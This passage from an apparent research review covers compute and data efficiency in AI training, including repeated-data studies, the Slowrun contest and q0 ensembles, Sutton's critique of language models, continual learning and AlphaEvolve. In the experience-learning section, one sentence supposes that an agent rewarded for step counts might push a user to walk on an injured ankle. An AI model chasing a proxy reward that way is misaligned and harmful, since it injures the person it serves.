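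Chance explains some of the failures. If researchers test 20 useless changes and accept a 5% risk of error on each, they should expect one false success. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compared 20 versions of a transformer, including the baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters. Six looked better than the baseline, but only two passed a test that corrected for the number of comparisons. One of those two then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters, leaving one clear success. The experiment didn't retune the settings for the larger size, and retuning might have made the unstable version work.

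Testing ideas only on small models can also lead developers to discard good ones. In the same experiment, a combination of two known changes was indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters but came first at 3 billion.

The speedrun in particular probably also favours ideas that don't scale. Its contestants added a component that mixes a little of the previous token into the current one, because attention is an inefficient way to look back a single position. This saves about 1.5 seconds in a small model, but a large model probably benefits less because it has many more attention heads and can easily use a few of them to do the same thing. The component builds in knowledge about language, which Sutton expects to lose value as compute grows, but it helps in a contest with a fixed, tiny target. The same contest also produced Muon, which is a general improvement, so a record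 time alone doesn't show whether a new idea will scale.

### Untapped gains or a lag in open models

All these comparisons use open models as the reference, and the best closed models may already be much more efficient. The hobbyist who wrote the 2025 speedrun account assumes that the large laboratories are ahead. METR found that most of the early speed-up came from published techniques, which also suggests that the early gains came from catching up rather than discovery.

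Muon is the best counterexample. People working in public found a roughly twofold saving in 2024, seven years after the transformer appeared, and developers of some of the largest open models then adopted it. Those developers, at least, had not already made this saving. Nobody outside the closed laboratories knows whether those laboratories already had something equivalent.

Magic's claim would be much stronger evidence if it held up, because DeepSeek V4 already uses Muon and mixture of experts, so neither can explain the gap. But Magic's own figures suggest a smaller lead over newer models. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark about 3.3 times. Dividing Magic's savings over Kimi K2 by these factors leaves an advantage of roughly 9 to 23 times, if the estimates are comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be further ahead, and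 OpenAI's loss fell faster during 2026, as one would expect if it had found large savings of its own.

A several-fold gain over published recipes therefore seems plausible, but no evidence yet supports a fiftyfold gain over the frontier. Magic could resolve much of the uncertainty by training a model with DeepSeek's published design on Magic's own data. A run of 10²² FLOP should cost around $30,000 at the prices Magic reports, and the remaining difference in loss would show how much of the saving comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

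## Learning more from less text: the Stanford and Slowrun experiments

Some training methods that save compute, such as Nous Research's token superposition, use more text, but the supply of text grows far more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute quadruples.

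The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split it evenly between larger models and more text, the text they need doubles every year. At that rate, it would rise from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in a little over three years. If compute grows only 2.3-fold a year, as current spending suggests, this would take about five years. The estimate leaves out private messages but already allows for training on the same text more than once.

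### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one full pass through a text collection. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that their models lost almost nothing from training on the same text for up to four epochs, and that the gains from more compute shrank quickly after that.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They define the value of a repeated token as

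η = (*U*_eq − *U*) / (*D* − *U*),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *D* is the total including repeats, and *U*_eq is the amount of new text that would give the same loss in a single pass. In one test, a model with about 1 billion parameters read 1 billion tokens four times and did as well as it would have done with about 2.8 billion new ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens had replaced about 1.8 billion new ones, so η was 0.59.

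A second epoch was nearly as good as new text. The average value of a repeated token fell to half after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 epochs, where *D*/*N* is the number of tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 epochs. With a fixed text collection, repetition was also worse for larger models, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

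For a dataset of 500 million tokens, the fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more compute to train a larger model or to run more epochs makes the model worse.

It is unclear how these results carry over to large runs. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) conclude in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with roughly Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, and that larger models and those with more text per parameter should repeat less. Chai and Xiong found instead that repetition is less harmful when there is more training text per parameter. They suspect that the disagreement comes from inferring η from a fitted formula rather than measuring it directly, as they did. Where the loss curve is flat, a tiny error in the loss produces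 a large error in the inferred η. Neither team fitted its results to models above 600 million parameters.

### Regularization and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so the limit they found may come more from the recipe than from the text. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the recipe. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

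The standard recipe soon failed because models with too many parameters or training epochs overfitted, learning details of the training text that did not help with other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages a model from fitting accidental details. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, up to 140 times the size that Chinchilla's ratio recommends for so little text. Extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large model gives a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

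Training several models and averaging their outputs worked even better. The models in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and see the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17.

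Data efficiency is the factor by which a method cuts the text needed to reach a given performance. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text as an ensemble of models to reach a loss of 3.17. Nobody can train that ensemble, so they extrapolated the estimate, first in the number of models and then in their size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data efficiency of 3.75, and the best single model reached 2.09.

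An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with 300 million parameters, which they trained on a mixture of the original text and new text written by the ensemble. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's 3.36, while the best model of that size without distillation had reached 3.57. Distillation kept 83% of the improvement in a model an eighth of the ensemble's size. The small model also beat the limit for single models, a loss of 3.43, which corresponds to a data efficiency of 2.29.

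The gains carried over to three simple tests of knowledge and reasoning that the team had not looked at while choosing its methods. On average, the best ensemble scored 9% better than the best model trained without strong weight decay. The advantage in data efficiency also persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount the team tried. As the amount of text increased, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for every recipe, so the advantage should stay constant at larger scales if the fitted curves continue to hold.

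### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started a public contest on the same question, which it describes in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on other text from the same source. The main category has almost no limit on compute. Other categories limit entrants to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips.

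The organisers first put their starting entry at 2.4 times the data efficiency of *modded-nanogpt*, the speedrun program. By 19 March, they reported tenfold data efficiency. Q Labs had trained ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, on the 100 million tokens, and together these matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens.

These two figures use different references. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, publish a curve of the best losses that standard nanochat models reached with different amounts of text, from 4.73 with 100 million tokens to 2.89 with 2 billion. Reading the contest's records off that one curve gives:

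| Entry | Machine-hours | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting entry, 26 February | 0.8 | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| One-hour category, 26 April | 1 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Two-hour category, 4 May | 2 | 3.144 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited category, 19 March | about 88 | 3.045 | 10 |
| Unlimited category, 23 April | 272 | 3.001 | 12.1 |

Measured against the same baseline, data efficiency rose from 3.9x to 10x in the first three weeks, so the improvement was smaller than it appears from the quoted figures.

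The table also roughly separates the gains from better methods from the gains from more compute. In two months, entrants raised data efficiency in the one-hour category by a factor of 1.6 with only slightly more compute. Their changes included shuffling the text before each epoch and running some of the middle layers several times, which adds calculation without adding parameters. The unlimited category gained another factor of two with about 270 times the compute. That compute helped only because entrants had methods that could use it, such as larger ensembles and training each model partly on the previous model's predictions.

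### How q0 works

An ordinary ensemble wastes compute because every member starts from random parameters and has to learn the basics again. In June 2026, Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, published q0, a method for producing many models with less compute. It has three steps.

**Cyclic training** repeats a two-epoch cycle. The learning rate starts high, so the parameters move far from their previous values. The rate then falls to 8% of its peak while weight decay rises, and the model settles into a new solution. The program saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle and starts the next cycle from a slightly randomised version of that copy. In the main experiment, two 1.8-billion-parameter models each went through 64 cycles, which produced 128 usable copies from two random starts.

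**Chain distillation.** After eight cycles, each model also starts learning from the copy saved just before it. Training reduces

(1 − α) *L*_text + α*T*² *L*_teacher,

where *L*_text measures errors in predicting the actual text, and *L*_teacher measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its predecessor. The weight α is 0.45, and *T*, which makes both sets of probabilities less extreme before the comparison, is 1.2. Suppose the next word is "sofa". The text shows only that "sofa" was right, while the predecessor's probabilities also show that "couch" was a reasonable guess and "Tuesday" was not. Without this step, the final loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, which on the nanochat curve lowers data efficiency from about 12 to 10.8.

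**Learned weighting.** The program finally gives each saved copy *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, choosing the weights to minimise

−(1/*n*) Σₜ ln(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢₜ)

on about 132,000 tokens that no copy has trained on. Here *p*ᵢₜ is the probability that copy *i* gives to the correct token at position *t*. This favours copies that correct each other's mistakes. When the program could keep only eight, it chose just two of the eight copies that were best individually.

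With 256 epochs in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003, or a data efficiency of about 12. Eight separately trained models using the same number of epochs reached a data efficiency of ten, which q0 matched after about 56 epochs. With 960 epochs, q0 reached 12.9, only slightly ahead of the contest's April record. Nearly four times the training therefore raised data efficiency by less than a tenth. The advance is mainly that q0 needs much less training.

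Much of the 12.9 also comes from using the nanochat curve as the reference. The same team's ordinary training run had a loss of 3.802 after one epoch, which already counts as a data efficiency of 2.3 on that curve, and four epochs raise it to 4.0. Compared with the team's own single-epoch run, 960 epochs of q0 improve data efficiency by a factor of 5.6. This is similar to the Stanford result, although the Stanford team compared its methods with a recipe that already repeated its text.

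### What the gains cost

According to Q Labs, one hour on the contest machine provides about 100 times the compute of an ordinary single-epoch nanochat run. The tenfold gain in data efficiency therefore took roughly 9,000 times the compute of an ordinary run, and the April record took 27,000 times. If the text exists, training on ten times as much of it takes far less compute, about 100 times that of an ordinary run even with a model ten times as large.

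The cost becomes prohibitive at the scale of a frontier model. A model with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens has 18 parameters for every token. With DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the same ratio gives about 600 trillion parameters, and a single epoch would take

6 × 6 × 10¹⁴ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

or about 240 times the estimated compute for Grok 4. A developer could use milder versions, with a few epochs and a small ensemble, but should expect smaller gains. The full method makes more sense where text is scarce and the model can stay small, as with the hospital records in Welling's example.

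q0 also costs more to run. Its lowest loss takes all the saved copies, although 16 do nearly as well as 128, and Mandal and colleagues did not try to distil them into one model. Most of their results come from a single training run per configuration, though repeated runs during development differed by only about 0.001.

No test has come close to the scale of the largest models. The Stanford team's 1.6 billion tokens are about a 20,000th of DeepSeek's training text, and there appears to be no published Slowrun result above 12.9. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on 1 billion tokens. The model did better when each update used a smaller batch of text, and when the program repacked documents into new sequences for each pass through the data. Small batches keep fewer chips busy, so more chips do not always help, even under a deadline.

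These experiments still make a strong case that better training methods can raise the limit on how much a model learns from a given text. For 100 million tokens, either version of the Chinchilla formula puts the loss above 4, even for an infinitely large model. The formula describes one training recipe with a single pass over the data. q0 used a different recipe and reached 2.99, which is well below that limit, although differences in the text make the comparison inexact.

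### The comparison with people

The main reason to think that much larger gains are possible is that people learn language from so little of it. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million after 14 years, or 130 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro saw

3.3 × 10¹³ / 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 250,000

times as many.

The compute comparison is much less certain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match what the brain does, and found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds) comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, or about 500 times as much. With Carlsmith's range, the factor could be from 5 to 50,000.

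If both central estimates are right, people are unusual mainly in how much computation they do for each word. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every token it hears, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's training used about 3 × 10¹¹ per token. The longest q0 run used roughly 10¹³ per unique token, so the Slowrun approach moves closer to the human ratio of computation to text, though most of what a brain does has nothing to do with language.

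One objection is that evolution did much of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 times as much space even at one byte each. The genome can hardly store a comparable amount of knowledge, but it can specify a good learning method and some useful starting assumptions. AI researchers are looking for the same kind of thing, so evolution doesn't show that machines must need more text. It suggests that the search could be long, though, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and involved an enormous number of animals.

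People also learn from their senses. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, which is close to the size of DeepSeek's training text. But people who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason normally, and deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far less language than hearing people. So no single sense can be essential. The objection still has some force, because blind and deaf people have other senses and can act on the world.

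Children also choose what to pay attention to. They ask questions and try things out to find information they lack, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. This probably explains part of the gap. Developers could partly copy this behavior, for example by letting a model select its own training text.

Finally, a language model can answer questions on far more subjects than any person can, from tax law to organic chemistry, and in dozens of languages. Nobody could learn all that from 100 million words, so much of the 250,000-fold difference reflects breadth. The Slowrun results allow a fairer comparison, since those models are trained on about as much language as a child gets. The best q0 ensemble correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a test of simple school science where guessing gives about 25%. Most adolescents would surely do better, so breadth is unlikely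 to explain the whole gap. However, Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token. Training a model to do that may be a poor way to teach it what a child learns.

The human example thus shows that a learner can become generally capable with little text, but not how to build such a learner or when that will happen. It is also weak evidence for any particular gain in compute efficiency, because at the low end of the range the gain would be only fivefold.

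### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write more training text. Text derived from the original collection contains no new facts, but it can still help because ordinary training extracts only part of what a text contains. In the Stanford experiments, a model with 300 million parameters wrote text, and a new model of the same size trained on both that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly beat the first and matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Other researchers had found that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the training data.

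Qin and colleagues compared paraphrasing text with repeating it. For the paraphrases, a small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for instance as a list of questions or a table. The benefit of both methods approached a limit as the amount of extra text grew. According to the fitted formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can add at most about four times the original text, and paraphrasing at most 0.7 times. At 7 billion parameters, these limits fall to about 1.5 and 0.03 times.

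The second pair of figures deserves little weight, since the largest model in the experiment had only 600 million parameters. The model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion, and paraphrases from a better model might have helped larger models more. Earlier studies that Qin and colleagues cite were more favourable to paraphrasing. In one, a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times as fast. But a method that speeds up training when text is plentiful may still reach a limit when text is scarce.

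*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* examines a different use of spare compute, which is to train a model on artificial data, such as sequences from a formal language, before training it on any human text. This can teach the model to track patterns over long distances, but not what words refer to.

Synthetic data can add information that the original text lacks when something outside the model checks it, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero's practice games. A program can run generated code, and a proof checker can reject a false proof. Generated text about medicine or history has no comparable check, so for these subjects developers still depend on what people observe and write down.

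## Sutton's case against language models, and learning from experience

Rich Sutton thinks this dependence on what people write down will eventually hold language models back. Many developers disagree and treat their models as the best confirmation of his 2019 essay. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at leading companies routinely ask whether a new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, and assume that language models are.

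### What Sutton now argues

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation. He distinguished this from learning what will happen, which a person or an animal does by acting and observing the result. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

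He also thinks that pre-training has no standard of truth. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test its beliefs. A model in pre-training has only a record of what people wrote. Once a developer releases the model, its parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from anything unexpected that happens in use.

Sutton considers this last point decisive because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents, so every agent must rely on approximations that suit its own part of the world. For example, a new employee learns on the job what a particular client likes, which no training data could have contained in advance.

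Sutton grants that language models make good use of computation up to the limits of the internet. But he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and if they do, "it will be another instance of the bitter lesson". In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and his former student Javed, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He praised them as an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates makes up 20 to 25% of intelligence.

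In the same interview, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed said that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good, and Sutton added that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Their host, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it itself. His reply implies that simulation works where a company can afford the engineers. The Stanford experiments are also evidence against rejecting all synthetic data, since synthetic text helped a model learn more from the same 200 million tokens.

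Sutton had a commercial interest in this conversation because he was seeking investment from his hosts. But he told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### The replies of Patel and Karpathy

Patel accepts that most future compute will go into learning from experience. He thinks imitation is a good way to start, because a pre-trained model gets some answers right, which RL can then reinforce.

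The arithmetic of RL supports him. GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 16% accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam when its RL began. On a problem with that success rate, 94% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer. A network with random parameters that picks from 100,000 possible tokens would get a one-token answer right in about one group in 6,000, and would almost never write a correct program. AlphaZero could start from random parameters because even random play against itself produces some wins.

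Sutton replied that researchers can always start with human knowledge and that doing so isn't bad in principle. In practice, he said, they become attached to it, and more scalable methods then overtake them. The record is mixed. AlphaZero did better without human games, but the strongest chess engine of 2021 still used a hand-designed search.

The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so people have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. No one gives an infant examples of which muscles to move. Sutton's point matters most for robots, while Patel's is more relevant to law or programming, which people learn largely from one another.

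According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), Karpathy agrees with Sutton that language models are not the product of one clean algorithm, because people select the data, fine-tune the model and design the rewards. But he doubts that animals learn from nothing either. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) quotes his example of zebras, which can walk as soon as they are born. RL during a zebra's lifetime can't explain that, so the ability must come from evolution. Karpathy regards pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution. It produces "ghosts", imitations of people distilled from their documents, although thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* notes that Karpathy wants to make them more like animals over time.

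Karpathy doesn't think AlphaZero settles the question, because Go is simple and closed, and it's hard to see what the equivalent would be in the messy real world.

Sutton's appeal to evolution has a weak point. TBPN Digest reports his view that animals are born with billions of parameters already trained, but the human genome is too small to store that many. Evolution must supply something closer to the general learning method he is looking for, though the zebra shows that it can also supply specific skills.

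Sutton expects developers to copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy continue from there, rather than start every machine from nothing. He and Karpathy both want to give machines a head start, but they disagree about whether it should come from human text or from another machine's experience.

### Agents that learn from a stream of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, described the alternative in an April 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, and that the amount of experience will far exceed the human data used to train today's systems.

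Such an agent would act and learn in one continuous stream for months or years. Its rewards would come from measured effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of its answer. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would also learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to plan.

Reasoning models already learn by trial and reward, but on short, separate problems that people have chosen, and their training ends before release. A continuous agent faces much longer delays. Sutton's answer to Patel's example of a start-up that pays off after ten years is temporal-difference learning. The agent learns a value function *V*, which estimates the future reward from each situation. After moving from situation *s* to *s*′ and receiving reward *r*, it calculates

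δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose a chess program scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and estimates its chance of winning at 50%. It takes a piece, and the estimate rises to 70%. The 0.2 increase reinforces the capture immediately instead of after the game ends.

This works only as well as the reward and the value estimates. An agent rewarded for step counts might encourage a user to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward with user feedback, which brings back human judgement, though much less of it than pre-training uses.

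### The OaK architecture

Sutton told Patel that an agent needs four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. *The Oak Architecture*, his NeurIPS summary of a conference talk, describes a more detailed design called OaK, which adds three requirements: every part must keep learning, every learned weight must have its own adjustable learning speed, and the agent must keep creating its own abstractions.

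It creates an abstraction in five steps. A household robot might go through them as follows:

1. It constructs a feature, such as one that is active when a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature active.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving that achieves the subtask, with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option, such as where the robot will be afterwards and how long it takes.
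5. It plans with that model and treats "open the door" as a single step.

If each option takes 1,000 small movements, a plan of ten options covers 10,000 movements, but the search only has to look ten steps ahead. Although a programmer could write such options by hand, in OaK the agent has to find them itself, because nobody can say in advance which abstractions will suit its world.

Nobody has demonstrated the whole architecture, and Sutton told Sequoia that he has "a vision and inklings" of how the steps can work. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped build, learned a model and then planned with it in board games and Atari video games, so Sutton went too far when he also said that no system had yet done this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

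The individual learning speeds are better developed. Sutton published a method for them in 1992, called IDBD, and *Learning to Forget* (2026), a paper on continual learning, sets it out. A simple network multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. If its prediction is off by δ, the method changes each weight by *α*ᵢ δ *x*ᵢ, where the step size *α*ᵢ is exp(*β*ᵢ). Before that, it adjusts

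*β*ᵢ ← *β*ᵢ + *θ* δ *x*ᵢ *h*ᵢ.

Here *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and *θ* sets how fast the step sizes adapt. If the new correction points the same way as recent ones, the step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, as they do when an input is only noise, the step size shrinks. A fall of 0.69 in *β*ᵢ halves the step size.

Sutton sees this as part of the solution to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned before. If most weights have tiny step sizes, training on a new example can change the few weights that need it and barely alter the rest.

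### Why networks lose the ability to learn

Networks that train for a long time can have the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which they gradually become worse at learning anything new. Sutton and five colleagues at the University of Alberta measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024).

Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team paired up 1,000 classes of object, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new images of those two classes, and then trained the same network on the next pair. Later tasks were no harder on average, so falling scores meant the network was learning less well. On early tasks it reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple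 linear network or worse, whatever step size the team had chosen.

The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. The team compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first, but reduced it after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch, a loss the team compares to removing a notable advance such as batch normalisation.

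For RL, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. In RL, an agent's changing behaviour changes the data it learns from, even when the environment stays the same.

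In the CIFAR-100 and robot experiments, many of the network's units became almost permanently inactive. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different things, but long training can use up that variety. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the output. At each step, it gives new random incoming weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful units. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't disturb the network as they begin to learn. The method prevented the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on ImageNet.

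The paper claims that only methods which keep adding variety maintain plasticity indefinitely, but its own results are less clear. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay, adds no randomness, yet the ImageNet network trained with it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the robot experiments, the team always paired continual backpropagation with a little L2, because without it the results depended too much on the settings. Ordinary tools may therefore prevent much of the loss of plasticity, although three popular ones (the Adam optimiser, dropout and normalisation) made it worse.

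It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. A systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network, so Dohare and colleagues used smaller image and control networks. Pre-training mixes all subjects from the start, so it is more like one long task than a series of changing ones. Loss of plasticity should matter more if a developer wants to keep training the same model on new material for years. Dohare and colleagues note that developers commonly discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together.

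### What existed by late 2026

A few language models already learn from use, though not in the way Sutton wants. Javed mentions Tab and Composer, two models from the code-editor company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the shared model with a large batch, because training on one example at a time would damage what the model has learned. An individual user can't teach a personal copy something specific.

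Google researchers proposed a more ambitious approach, Nested Learning, in November 2025. Different parts of the network update at different speeds, so some parts can take in new information quickly while others preserve older knowledge. Google reported that a test model called Hope predicted text better than comparable transformers. But the models were small, and better prediction on standard tests doesn't show that a model can learn a job over several months.

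Javed thinks his and Sutton's algorithms could give language models continual learning, but only if a developer uses them to train a new model from scratch, because the step sizes have to develop alongside the knowledge. If he is right, testing the idea at full size would cost as much as a large pre-training run, which may explain why no such test appears to be public.

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, which adapts Sutton's 1992 method to neural networks. In the founders' own tests, NetworkIDBD identified the inputs that predicted something, while the standard optimiser also learned from noise. The result is encouraging for one component of OaK, but it is little evidence of how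 a complete agent would perform.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed calls this impossible with current technology. Sutton estimates that computers improve a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts in a decade, the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, the ten-year gain is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29-fold, and the limit today would be less than 600 watts.

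Silver is pursuing a similar idea with far more money and hardware. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. In September it confirmed six senior hires, four of them from DeepMind. It doesn't appear to have published any research results, so the investment reflects confidence in Silver and his plan but isn't evidence that the plan works.

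### Which of Sutton's limits have appeared

Sutton was right that imitation alone would not be enough. Much of the recent progress has come from RL, and the supply of new text is a constraint. But systems that learn only from experience have not displaced language models. Developers added RL to models that had first learned from human text, as Patel said they would, and capabilities kept rising steadily.

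Sutton's claim that language models have no goal fits base models better than reasoning models, which developers train to get correct answers. He makes an exception for mathematics, where the rules are known and finding a proof resembles ordinary planning. The evidence is stronger against his claim that the models don't adjust to surprises. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unexplained rules of most ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with fixed parameters, using only its record of the game so far. Astra learned from experience in a practical sense, but what it learned lasts only as long as the record or its notes.

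In June 2026 Sutton also argued that generative AI is incapable of real discovery because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. This fits METR's finding that its staff couldn't use any of the AI tests that models designed. The argument is much weaker where a program can evaluate the outputs, for instance by checking a proof or timing code.

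Permanent learning on the job remains the clearest gap. To see how much it matters, a company could give two assistants the same work for six months. One would keep its parameters fixed and rely on notes, while the other would update its parameters after each task. Regular tests would cover new work and lessons from the first month. If the assistant with notes did as well as the other, better memory would be enough and Sutton's main objection would be much weaker. If the assistant that updated its parameters did better without forgetting earlier lessons, Sutton would be right about continual learning.

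Even then, if the winner had started as an ordinary language model, Patel would be right that human text is a good place to begin. To support Sutton's stronger claim, a system would have to reach comparable skill in work outside games without pre-training on human text, and keep improving with experience.

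## AI systems that search for better algorithms

Sutton advised researchers to build methods of discovery into AI systems and leave out what people have already discovered. AI research itself has rarely worked that way. People invented the transformer, GRPO and Muon, and decided which ideas to test. If a program could find such improvements by search and learning, more compute would also speed up the discovery of algorithms, and the bitter lesson would apply to AI research too.

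### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
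3. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. A database stores the results, and the next prompts draw on the best of them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this kind of search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. A model trained on a lot of code proposes changes that are more likely to work than random mutations, so the search wastes fewer attempts. AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger model to suggest better ideas.

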